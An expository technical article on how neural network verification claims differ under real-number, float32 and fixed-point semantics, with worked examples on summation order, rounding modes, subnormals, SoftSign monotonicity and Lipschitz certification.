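# Real-number and floating-point semantics as the target of neural network verification

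## What verifiers prove and how computers round

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. The program that searches for the proof, called a verifier, covers every input in the set, not just the ones somebody tests. The set might be all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a fixed amount. Engineers want such guarantees for networks in cars, aircraft and robots, where good average accuracy is not enough. The field has held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools and 3,618 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

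Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. The computers that run networks round nearly every number they compute.

### Networks and their properties

The usual object of study is the feed-forward ReLU network, which passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes layer ℓ as

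a_ℓ = W_ℓ z_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ,  z_ℓ = φ_ℓ(a_ℓ).

Here z_{ℓ−1} is the output of the previous layer (z_0 is the input to the network), W_ℓ is a matrix of weights and b_ℓ is a vector of biases. Training sets the weights and biases before verification starts. The activation function φ_ℓ acts on each component separately. In the hidden layers it is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Each component of a_ℓ is a dot product plus a bias, computed by multiplying each incoming number by its weight, adding up the products and then adding the bias. Almost all the arithmetic in such a network consists of these sums.

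A safety property has the form "for every input x in a region D_in, the output f(x) lies in a set D_out". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) likens the input and output conditions to the pre-condition and post-condition of a program. For a collision-avoidance network, D_in might be a range of positions and speeds of another aircraft, and D_out the outputs that do not recommend turning towards it.

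Local robustness is the most familiar case. It concerns classifiers, networks that compute one score per class and choose the class with the highest score. Suppose the network assigns class i to an input x. It is robust at x within distance ε if it also assigns class i to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the distance may be Euclidean or may be the largest change in any single component. The condition is easier to handle as a statement about margins. For each competing class j, the margin at x′ is

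m_j(x′) = f(x′)_i − f(x′)_j,

and the network is robust at x when every margin stays above zero over the whole region. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append one more layer to the network so that it outputs the margins directly, and ask for f(x′) ≥ 0. The choice between > and ≥ matters only when two classes tie. It is not quite a pedantic point, because rounding can turn a slightly negative margin into exactly zero.

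### How verifiers reach a verdict

A verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property really holds whenever the answer is "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. A program can be trivially sound by always answering "unknown", or trivially complete by always answering "true". Szász and colleagues point out that an ordinary search for misclassified inputs is also complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds nothing, but that answer is not a proof. Because a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, the competition's organisers give 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", but deduct 150 for an incorrect one. A certificate is a verifier's statement that it has proved a property for a given network and input region.

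A toy network can illustrate the main methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and a margin of 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ + h₂ = |x|, which is at most 1, the margin is always at least 0.5, so the property "the margin is positive" is true.

Constraint solving is an exact method. It encodes each ReLU as a choice between two cases (the incoming number is positive and passes through, or it is negative and the output is zero) and uses a general-purpose solver to search for an input that makes the margin zero or less. If none exists, the property holds. The solvers use either logic (satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT) or optimisation (mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP). A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases (the toy network has four), and the general decision problem is NP-complete, so exact methods slow down badly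 as networks grow.

Bound propagation is faster than exact verification but less precise. Its crudest form pushes intervals through the layers. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the margin, 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the result is "unknown". It is loose because the intervals don't capture the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large for the same x. Linear bounds in x do capture this. On this region h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and the margin is at least 0.5, which proves the property. On larger networks linear bounds fail too, because they lose the same kind of information.

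Branch and bound recovers the precision that the approximation loses. If the toy region is split at x = 0, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1 on the right half, while h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1 on the left. Even the crude intervals then give a margin of at least 0.5 on both halves. A verifier can split the input region in this way or fix the sign of one uncertain neuron. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the procedure ends when every subproblem has a proof or one of them yields a counterexample. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states that the leading complete verifiers, including SMT-based ones, can all be seen as forms of branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it computes in bulk on graphics processors.

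Lipschitz-based certification needs less computation but proves only robustness. It computes a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves, then checks that the margin at x exceeds L·ε. The check takes milliseconds per input. The method is sound but far from complete, because L usually overstates the network's sensitivity.

The toy example used ordinary algebra at every step, so it assumed that 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ has the same value whichever subtraction comes first.

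### Float32

PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning libraries, compute by default in the 32-bit floating-point format of the IEEE 754 standard, known as float32, binary32 or single precision. Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. An ordinary float32 number has the form

±1.f × 2^e,

and the format spends one bit on the sign, eight on the exponent e and 23 on the fraction f. The chip maker NVIDIA, in a white paper on the standard, gives −192 as an example: the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the fraction is .5, because 192 = 1.5 × 2⁷. The leading 1 is always there, so the format does not store it, and a number has 24 significant bits in all. Exponents run from −126 to 127.

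The float32 numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are evenly spaced, 2^(e−23) apart. Just above 1 the gap is 2⁻²³, roughly 0.00000012. It doubles at every power of two and reaches 2 at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, so float32 cannot represent 16,777,217.

The exact sum or product of two float32 numbers usually falls between two representable numbers. IEEE 754 requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the same value as computing the exact result and then rounding it (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*). The default rule rounds to the nearest representable number. If the exact result lies halfway between two of them, the rule picks the one whose last significant bit is 0. This tie-break, called "ties to even", avoids a steady drift in one direction over long sums.

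Rounding to nearest moves a number by at most half a gap. The relative error of a single operation is therefore at most u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, a figure that numerical analysts call the unit roundoff:

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where ∘ stands for any of the four basic operations and fl(·) for the computed result. For the 16-bit format the unit roundoff is 2⁻¹¹, for the 64-bit format 2⁻⁵³. Most of the theory of rounding error rests on this one formula. It breaks down at both ends of the range.

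The largest finite float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A result too large for the format overflows, and under the default rounding rule the computer returns infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity produces NaN ("not a number"), a special value that makes nearly every result computed from it NaN as well.

In single precision, 2⁻¹²⁶ is the smallest positive number with the full 24 significant bits. The subnormal numbers lie between it and zero. They give up the leading 1 and are evenly spaced, 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart. A multiplication or division whose result falls in this range has an absolute error of up to 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which may be large relative to the result. Subnormals need special treatment in hardware, and *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi et al., 2021) notes that it is not uncommon for manufacturers to leave them out to save time or chip area. Other systems offer a choice. For example,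 NVIDIA's compiler has a flag, off by default, that flushes subnormals to zero. With the flag on, subtracting two different numbers can give zero. Subtracting 2⁻¹²⁶ from 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ should give 2⁻¹²⁷, but that is subnormal, so the processor returns 0.

### One sum, several answers

In float32, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 is 16,777,217, halfway between the representable neighbours 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The default rounding mode breaks such ties by choosing the neighbour that is an even multiple of the gap between them. The gap here is 2, and the neighbours are 8,388,608 and 8,388,609 times that gap, so the sum rounds to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴.

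Subtracting first gives 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0 exactly, and adding 1 then gives 1, without any rounding. The same three numbers therefore sum to 0 in one order and 1 in the other, even though every operation follows the standard. Szász and colleagues use the left-to-right sum to show the effect of precision, since it comes out as 1 in the 64-bit format. The result also depends on the rounding rule. A processor set to round upwards would compute 2²⁴ + 1 as 16,777,218, so the left-to-right sum would be 2.

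Floating-point addition is commutative, so a + b always equals b + a. It is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), even when the numbers are small. An example from NVIDIA adds the next floating-point numbers above 2, 1 and 8. One bracketing gives 11 + 2⁻¹⁹ and the other gives 11 + 2⁻²⁰, and neither result is the exact sum.

A neuron in the first layer of a network that reads a 28 × 28 pixel image has to add 784 products. In real arithmetic, the order of the additions does not affect the sum. Fasi and colleagues note that for built-in operations such as dot products, IEEE 754 leaves this order open and even permits a more precise internal format. *Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms* (Monroe and Job, 2020) counts the ways to add n terms, treating two ways as the same if they differ only in swapping the two operands of an addition. There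 are (2n − 3)!! of them, the product of all odd numbers up to 2n − 3. Three terms give 3 ways, ten terms give 34,459,425, and for 784 terms the count has more than 2,100 digits. Many of these orders will return the same float32 number for a given input, but they are not guaranteed to.

Only a few summation orders are used in practice. A plain loop in C adds from left to right. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, sums pairwise by default: it halves the list, sums each half and adds the two results. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs NumPy's routine on one Apple processor and finds eight separate running totals inside each block of 128 numbers. Such schemes are faster on parallel hardware. A left-to-right sum of 784 terms needs 783 additions one after another, whereas a balanced tree needs 10 rounds, and the additions within each round can run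 in parallel. A kernel, the compiled routine that carries out an operation such as a matrix product on given hardware, may also use the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. In an NVIDIA example, the fused version returns the exact answer, 2⁻⁴⁶, while separate multiplication and addition return 0.

None of these choices is a bug, and the error from any of them is bounded. Murray uses a classical bound that holds for every order of summation. Leaving subnormals aside, the error in a dot product of n terms is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the absolute values of the products. For 784 terms in float32, that factor is about 0.00005. But when large positive and negative products cancel, the error can exceed the sum that remains. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in float32 gives 0 instead of 1. The error of 1 is tiny compared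 with the sum of the absolute values, which is more than 33 million, but it is as large as the correct answer.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, its three inputs all equal 1, and its output is a classifier's margin. The margin is 1 over the real numbers, but in float32 it is 0 or 1 depending on the kernel. A verifier that uses real arithmetic can therefore certify a positive margin without error even when the network computes 0. Making the verifier's own calculations more precise would not help, because the discrepancy comes from rounding in the network.

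Manino and colleagues observe that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, contains too little implementation detail for floating-point verification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found the same gap in the definition of robustness. The network function in it had no clear bit-level meaning, and they considered five convolution implementations available through PyTorch as candidate definitions of that function. The same weights give different functions under different arithmetic, so anyone who offers a proof about a network has to specify which function it covers.

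## Three meanings of one robustness claim

Take the neuron with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ again. Keep its first and last inputs at 1, but let the middle input be any number x from 0 to 1. The output is

y = (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴.

Over the real numbers y = x. In float32 the output depends on which two of the three terms the kernel adds first.

A kernel that works from left to right first computes 2²⁴ + x. Float32 numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the sum rounds back to 2²⁴ for every x in the range, as it already did for x = 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives y = 0.

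A kernel that cancels the two large terms first computes 0 + x. That needs no rounding, so y = x again.

The remaining order starts with x − 2²⁴. Float32 numbers with magnitude just below 2²⁴ are only 1 apart, so the result rounds to −2²⁴ if x is at most 0.5 and to −2²⁴ + 1 if x is larger. Adding 2²⁴ then gives 0 or 1, so the neuron computes a step function.

Now consider two properties, "y > 0 on [0.25, 1]" and "y < 0.5 on [0, 1]".

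| Arithmetic | y > 0 on [0.25, 1] | y < 0.5 on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | holds | fails |
| Float32, (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ | fails | holds |
| Float32, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + x | holds | fails |
| Float32, 2²⁴ + (x − 2²⁴) | fails | fails |

The weights are the same in every row. Whether the neuron has either property is not a well-posed question until somebody picks a row.

### The claims written out

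Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, keep the network apart from its arithmetic. They write f for the network and ⟦f⟧ for an interpretation of it, meaning the function that results when a particular arithmetic evaluates f. The interpretation ⟦f⟧_ℝ uses exact real numbers, ⟦f⟧_float32 uses 32-bit IEEE floating point, and ⟦f⟧_int-k uses k-bit fixed-point numbers, for instance with k = 8. The statement to prove is then

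φ(x) ∧ ⟦f⟧(x) = y ⟹ ψ(y), for every x in the domain,

where φ is the condition on the inputs and ψ the condition on the outputs. They add that it is insufficient to specify the network without an interpretation, because a property can hold under one and fail under another.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude that verifying a real-valued or float32 network gives no formal guarantee about its fixed-point version. Each fixed-point layer computes its weighted sum in integers, shifts the sum right by a set number of bits, drops the remainder, and clips the result to the allowed range. With weight 1, bias 0 and a shift of two bits, a neuron should divide its input by four, but the inputs 1, 2 and 3 all give 0. One advantage of integers is that their addition is associative, so the order of summation does not affect the result.

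In float32 it does not drop out, and the symbol ⟦f⟧_float32 is ambiguous as it stands: the table has three candidates for it. So let τ stand for a complete recipe for executing the network, including the order of every sum, and write ⟦f⟧_τ for the function it computes. Let M be the set of finite float32 numbers, n the number of inputs, and T the set of recipes that the deployment environment permits. With D_in and D_out as the input region and the acceptable outputs, the three claims are:

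(R) For every x in D_in, ⟦f⟧_ℝ(x) lies in D_out.

(F) For every x in D_in ∩ Mⁿ, ⟦f⟧_τ(x) lies in D_out, where τ is one fixed recipe.

(E) For every x in D_in ∩ Mⁿ and every τ in T, ⟦f⟧_τ(x) lies in D_out.

Claim E follows the formulation of Szász and colleagues, in which the deployed network returns a set of possible outputs for each input. If the environment permits all three orders, the neuron above returns {0, 0.75, 1} for x = 0.75. E requires the whole set to lie in D_out. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for R, and practically sound if they are correct for E.

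The claim should cover a set of summation orders because one machine can change the order even when the network stays the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a graphics processor computes a sum in three stages. Each thread adds its own numbers, groups of threads combine their partial sums, and the groups then combine theirs. The number of threads, the amount of data per thread and the number of groups all affect the order. Autotuners choose these settings by timing many configurations and keeping the fastest. The order can also depend on how many other requests the processor is serving in the same batch.

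The usual definition of robustness compares the class at x′ with the class at x, but under E the class at x may vary from run to run. The property must therefore specify the class in advance, for example as the correct label. Otherwise, two runs that classify the same photograph differently could count as a violation under one reading and as two robust classifications under another.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once, as a graph in the proof assistant Lean, and then evaluates that graph over the reals, float32 or intervals. It includes a bit-level model of float32 and proves that the model's core operations return the exact result rounded to float32, as long as no infinity or NaN appears. The proof does not cover real GPU kernels. For each kernel, *TorchLean* instead states that it should agree with the float32 interpretation under listed conditions,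 including rounding mode, summation order and determinism, and records this agreement as an assumption where it has only been tested.

### Inputs, function and output

Moving from R to F changes the inputs as well as the function. The interval [0.25, 1] contains infinitely many real numbers but only 16,777,217 float32 numbers, so a computer could check F for a one-input network by trying them all. Even small images have too many possible inputs for this. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) count 3³⁰⁷² possible images when each of 3,072 pixel values can stay the same or move one step up or down on an 8-bit scale.

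Because R covers more points, it can fail at a point that the deployed network will never receive. An extreme case is the region within 10⁻⁹ of 1/3, which contains no float32 number. F and E therefore hold there for any property, while R may well fail. Nobody deliberately certifies regions that small, but the example shows that neither F nor E implies R, even for a network whose operations never round.

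Murray restricts the claim to representable inputs because they include everything that the float32 network can receive from the region. However, preprocessing can produce inputs outside the region. A program usually passes the 8-bit pixel value k to the network as k/255, and most of those fractions are not float32 numbers, so they are rounded before the first layer. Rounding can move a pixel on the edge of the region just outside it, where none of the three claims applies. The region can also include inputs that never occur. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes/no input, with yes encoded as 0 and no as 1. Verifiers commonly relax this to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and then have to prove the property for meaningless inputs such as 0.97.

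Replacing real arithmetic with floating point changes a network's function mainly through the sums, but it can also affect ReLU. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a kernel in which a language model had written ReLU as a test for "less than zero", which is exactly ReLU over the reals. But float32 has two zeros, +0 and −0. The test "−0 < 0" is false, so the kernel returned −0 where the reference implementation returns +0. The checker declined the kernel only because of that input. This difference would not affect a robustness property, because the two zeros compare as equal. It matters only if the property requires two programs to return the same bits.

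The output condition can change its meaning too, most often through ties. Let the margin in the running example be m = −y, on the region [0.25, 1]. Over the reals m = −x, so the classifier prefers the wrong class everywhere in the region. The left-to-right kernel computes m = 0. If the property is m ≥ 0, R fails and F holds, but if it is m > 0, both fail. Szász and colleagues use m ≥ 0, while Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, require strictly positive margins. Over the reals the choice affects only inputs exactly on the boundary between two classes, but in this floating-point example it changes the verdict for the whole region. A program must still return one class when two scores are equal, often the one with the lower index, and the property should match the program's tie-breaking rule.

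Szász and colleagues append a margin layer that subtracts one score from another, which adds one more rounded operation to the network. Murray instead defines the margin as the exact difference of the two computed scores, because a deployed classifier compares its scores rather than subtracting them. With subnormal numbers available, the two definitions always agree on the sign of the margin for finite scores. If the processor flushes subnormals to zero, the margin layer can output zero for scores that differ.

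Infinity and NaN have no counterpart in R. Over the reals, "y > 0 is false" means the same as "y ≤ 0". In float32 both comparisons are false when y is NaN, so a search for counterexamples that looks only for y ≤ 0 will miss that failure. Whether infinity or NaN appears may depend on the order in which terms are added. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gives an example with 32 terms, in a format where blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scale factor. The terms overflow to infinity when summed from left to right on an NVIDIA processor, but summing them in a balanced tree gives a finite number, about 3.3 × 10³⁸. Murray's definition of success for F therefore requires that no overflow occurs, and his theorem guarantees both a finite execution and a positive margin.

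### What "float32 execution" leaves open

IEEE 754 fixes the result of each basic operation once the format and rounding mode are known, but float32 and a summation order do not fully specify a computation. The running example is sensitive to most of the details they leave open.

If the rounding mode is set to round upwards, the left-to-right kernel outputs y = 2 for every positive x up to 1. This flips both verdicts in the second row of the table, even though the order of operations is unchanged. On NVIDIA processors, each floating-point instruction carries its own rounding mode, as NVIDIA explains, so a single kernel can mix modes.

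The width of the accumulator, which holds the running total, matters just as much. Older x86 processors hold intermediate results in an 80-bit format. In that format, 2²⁴ + x is exact for every float32 x in [0.25, 1], and subtracting 2²⁴ gives back x. But if the compiler stores the intermediate sum in memory as a float32, the sum rounds to 2²⁴ and the output is 0. NVIDIA's white paper warns that results can depend on this choice between a register and memory, which the programmer may never see. AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations* states that SPARK, a verification system for Ada programs, assumes every operation uses 32-bit or 64-bit IEEE arithmetic. It tells users to ensure that their platform meets this assumption and gives compiler switches that rule out the extended format on x86.

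Modern matrix hardware raises the same issue. For 16-bit inputs, Yang and colleagues assume that one tensor-core instruction adds several products and the incoming total exactly, then rounds once, and their measurements agree with this. Under this assumption, the order of the products within an instruction doesn't affect the result. A recipe for such hardware still has to record how many products each instruction adds, because that determines where rounding occurs.

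Fused multiply-add is easy to overlook because its use depends on the platform and the compiler. It doesn't change the result of the running example, since multiplying by 1 or by 2²⁴ is exact. When a product needs rounding, however, fusing the operations can change the result. The NVIDIA example gives 2⁻⁴⁶ with the fused operation and 0 without it, and both results comply with the standard.

Subnormals affect even the order that cancels the large terms first. With subnormals, that kernel returns x for every representable x between 0 and 1, so "y > 0 on (0, 1]" is true in the sense of F. If the processor flushes subnormals to zero, an input of 2⁻¹³⁰ gives y = 0 and the property fails. The effect is usually small. In Murray's error bounds, flushing raises the possible absolute error of a single operation from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶ and extends that error to additions, which otherwise have none. A certificate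 that uses the larger figure is valid whether or not the processor flushes. The extra error is negligible in float32, but the proof has to include it.

Networks that use more than sums, products and ReLU leave further gaps. Most mathematical libraries do not round functions such as the cosine correctly, and NVIDIA gives an example of a C program whose 32-bit and 64-bit builds return different values for the same cosine. Cordeiro and colleagues point to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Implementers subtract a constant from every score to avoid overflow. This does not change the result in real arithmetic, but the choice of constant affects floating-point rounding and is visible only in the source code.

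Writing the network as a C program, as Manino and colleagues describe, fixes the order of operations and turns F into a question about software. The compiled program's arithmetic can still vary, because C compilers often fail to preserve IEEE semantics. The theorem in the work on 4-bit dot products, for example, concerns separate float32 additions and multiplications, rounded to nearest, with subnormals. To match those conditions, that work disabled fused multiply-add in its kernels, then checked the generated machine code to confirm that it contained no fused or flush-to-zero instructions.

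### Which claims imply which

R and F are logically independent, as the first two rows of the table prove. The property "y > 0 on [0.25, 1]" is true under R and false under left-to-right F, while "y < 0.5 on [0, 1]" is false under R and true under the same F. R and F can also agree, since "0 ≤ y ≤ 1 on [0, 1]" holds in all four rows.

The weight of sixteen million, which may be unrealistic, is only for convenience. Dividing everything by 2²⁴ gives (1 + x) − 1 with x between 0 and 2⁻²⁴, and the same thing happens. A poster on Müller and colleagues' verifier, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, uses this small version to explain why order matters. The example only requires an output that is tiny compared with the terms that cancel to produce it. Independence alone does not establish whether trained networks behave like this near the inputs people care about, which is an empirical question.

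Because of this independence, a proof of R can be a false certificate for the running network, and a counterexample to R can also be misleading. For "y < 0.5 on [0, 1]", a verifier that works over the reals will correctly return x = 0.75 as a violation, but the left-to-right kernel outputs 0 there, which satisfies the property. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such phantom counterexamples have turned up on benchmarks from the verification competition. They are less dangerous than false certificates because anyone can check them by running the network on the reported input, whereas a false certificate provides no single input to test.

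E implies F for every recipe in T, but implies nothing about recipes outside T. Enlarging T makes E stronger and harder to prove. If T contains a single recipe, E and F coincide. Suppose T contains only the left-to-right order, and "y < 0.5 on [0, 1]" is true under E. If a library update introduces a kernel that cancels the large terms first, the property is false for the new order, which the proof, though correct, did not cover. One could in principle prove E by proving F for each recipe, but networks of any significant size have too many possible orders. The available proofs instead rely on bounds that hold for every order at once.

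Proving E for one number format also does not prove it for another. Müller and colleagues designed their verifier, GPUPoly, to capture all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. Murray found that GPUPoly has one version that certifies float64 execution and another that certifies float32 execution, and that ERAN, the toolkit that distributes it, always calls the float64 version. Float64 numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2⁻²⁸ apart, so in the running example y stays within 2⁻²⁸ of x for every order and rounding mode. The claim "y > 0 on [0.25, 1]" is therefore true under E for float64 but false for an ordinary float32 kernel that adds from left to right.

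### Rounding inside the verifier

Most verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, so they introduce rounding errors of their own, which are easily confused with the network's. Henzinger and colleagues describe the field's usual assumption as ⟦f⟧_float32 ≈ ⟦f⟧_ℝ and explain that it neglects rounding in both the network and the verification algorithm. A verifier can account for one kind of rounding while still neglecting the other.

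Suppose a verifier targets R but pushes the interval [0, 1] through the running example in ordinary float32. The lower end gives (2²⁴ + 0) − 2²⁴ = 0, and the upper end gives (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0. The verifier concludes that y is always 0 and certifies "y < 0.5 on [0, 1]". This is a bug in the verifier because its target is R and the certified claim is false over the reals.

The standard fix is directed rounding, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. The sum 2²⁴ + [0, 1] then becomes [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and the final interval is [0, 2]. This interval is correct but too wide to prove either property. A verifier that uses exact rational arithmetic computes the output interval [0.25, 1] for the region [0.25, 1], which proves "y > 0". This proof is valid for R, but the left-to-right float32 kernel still outputs 0 on the whole region.

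Several careful tools verify the network as a function over the real numbers. Murray studied a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact rationals and has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Its developers acknowledge that its answers are sound only if the network runs in real arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, uses directed rounding on a graphics processor, but its variables for every layer range over the real numbers, so it also targets real-number semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two checkers for the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces. One is written in C++ and computes in floating point. The other is written in Imandra and uses precise real arithmetic, which removes a source of error from the checking but makes it slower. The proof it checks is still about the real-number network.

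The three meanings are not completely separate. The float32 interval [0, 2] contains every output that the left-to-right kernel can produce, in any rounding mode, because rounding preserves order. If a verifier repeats the network's own operations in the same format and sequence, rounding outwards each time, its intervals enclose both the real values and the network's rounded values. Murray uses this argument to explain why GPUPoly needs no separate error allowance for additions. The guarantee no longer holds once the verifier works in higher precision or simplifies the algebra, for example by cancelling 2²⁴ against −2²⁴ before it substitutes any numbers. Most precise verifiers simplify this way to keep track of dependencies between neurons, so they have to add the network's rounding error back in explicitly to prove F or E.

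Choosing R is legitimate as long as the choice is stated. *LARK* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check GPU kernels written by language models, lists exact arithmetic among its premises. It also treats the processor's approximate instructions as exact and a rounded constant such as log₂ e as its true value. *LARK* tests its formal specification against the original program on random inputs and reports the result as evidence, not proof. Readers can tell from the stated premises that a theorem from such a system is about the kernel's formula, and that rounding needs a separate argument.

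## Properties that hold in one arithmetic and fail in the other

Besides bounds on an output, such as "y > 0 on [0.25, 1]", people want to prove that a function never decreases, that a small change in the input has a small effect on the output, or that two programs compute the same thing. Theorists also ask whether a network with some desirable behaviour exists. The answer to each of these questions can differ between real and floating-point arithmetic.

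### Monotonicity

SoftSign is an activation function that serves as a cheap replacement for the sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

Over the reals, the softsign function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases. For positive x it equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), which grows with x. Manino and colleagues show that the obvious one-line C implementation does decrease in float32. Its output is smaller at 15.00000286102294921875, the third float32 number above 15, than at 15.

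At 15 nothing rounds. The denominator is 16 and the quotient is 15/16 = 0.9375, which float32 represents exactly.

For the other input, let d = 2⁻²⁰, the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers from 8 to 16. The input is 15 + 3d, so the exact denominator is 16 + 3d. From 16 upwards the gap is 2d, and 16 + 3d lies halfway between 16 + 2d and 16 + 4d. Ties round to the even multiple of the gap, so the computed denominator is 16 + 4d. This is too large by d, which pushes the quotient just below 0.9375, and it rounds to the next float32 number below that, 0.93749994. The exact value of SoftSign at this input is slightly above 0.9375.

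The neighbouring inputs follow the same pattern. Here s = 2⁻²⁴ is the gap between float32 numbers from 0.5 to 1.

| Input | Exact denominator | Float32 denominator | Float32 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + d | 16 + d | 16 | 0.9375 + s |
| 15 + 2d | 16 + 2d | 16 + 2d | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3d | 16 + 3d | 16 + 4d | 0.9375 − s |
| 15 + 4d | 16 + 4d | 16 + 4d | 0.9375 |

The exact function is almost flat here. It rises by only one s over about 16 input steps, so rounding the denominator affects the result much more than the function's real growth does.

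The C version of SoftSign can decrease as its input increases because it rounds twice, once for the denominator and once for the quotient. Rounding preserves order, so a version that rounded the exact value only once would be non-decreasing.

The drop is only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but it breaks the common shortcut of bounding a non-decreasing function on an interval by evaluating it only at the two ends. On the interval from 15 to 15 + 4d, both ends give 0.9375, yet the float32 function also takes a larger and a smaller value in between. An interval analysis that treats the addition and the division separately avoids the mistake. Manino and colleagues use a version of the shortcut in their benchmark to bound the outputs of small recurrent networks called Hopfield networks. They run only the two extreme inputs, on the grounds that the networks are monotone. Some of these networks use SoftSign, and for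 them the argument is a proof over the reals but has a small gap in float32. The gap could matter when a limit exactly equals an extreme output.

Adding an allowance to the property makes it true in both arithmetics: if x₂ ≥ x₁, then SoftSign(x₂) ≥ SoftSign(x₁) − 3 × 10⁻⁷. The allowance is large enough because the two roundings together change each result by less than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Other functions also have properties that fail in float32. Manino and colleagues checked 115 mathematical properties of activation functions and library functions, such as the exponential, on all possible float32 inputs and found that 29 fail. Some identities fail in every implementation. For instance, log(exp(x)) = x fails at x = 2⁻³⁰ even if the library rounds both functions correctly, because exp(x) rounds to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The periodicity of cosine is hard to state in float32, since no float32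 number equals 2π. The symmetry SoftSign(−x) = −SoftSign(x) does hold exactly in float32, because rounding to nearest treats positive and negative numbers alike, but it would fail on a processor set to round upwards.

### Sensitivity

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all inputs a and b. Murray states that a network executed in floating point has no such constant, because rounding may make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are.

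Taken literally, this claim is too strong for representable inputs. There are finitely many of them, so if every output is finite, the largest slope between any two inputs is a Lipschitz constant, but it can be too large to be useful.

Over the reals, the left-to-right kernel of the running example, y = (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, has slope 1. In float32, its slope reaches 2²⁴ just past the interval studied so far. At x = 1, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 is a tie and rounds down to 2²⁴, so y = 0. At the next float32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³, the sum lies just above the halfway point and rounds up to 2²⁴ + 2, so y = 2. The output rises by 2 over a distance of 2⁻²³. With L = 2²⁴ and ε = 0.1, a Lipschitz-based certifier would require a margin of about 1.7 million.

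Additional rounding can make the slope even steeper. Adding 1 to the input first gives y = ((x + 1) + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, which jumps from 0 to 2 between x = 2⁻²⁴ and the next float32 number, only 2⁻⁴⁷ away. The slope between these points is 2⁴⁸, while over the reals it is still 1. Another such addition, with the constant 2⁻²⁴, raises it to 2⁷². The weight on x is 1 throughout, so a constant that a certifier computes from the weights does not reflect these jumps. Murray's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a Lipschitz constant exists but is useless for certification.

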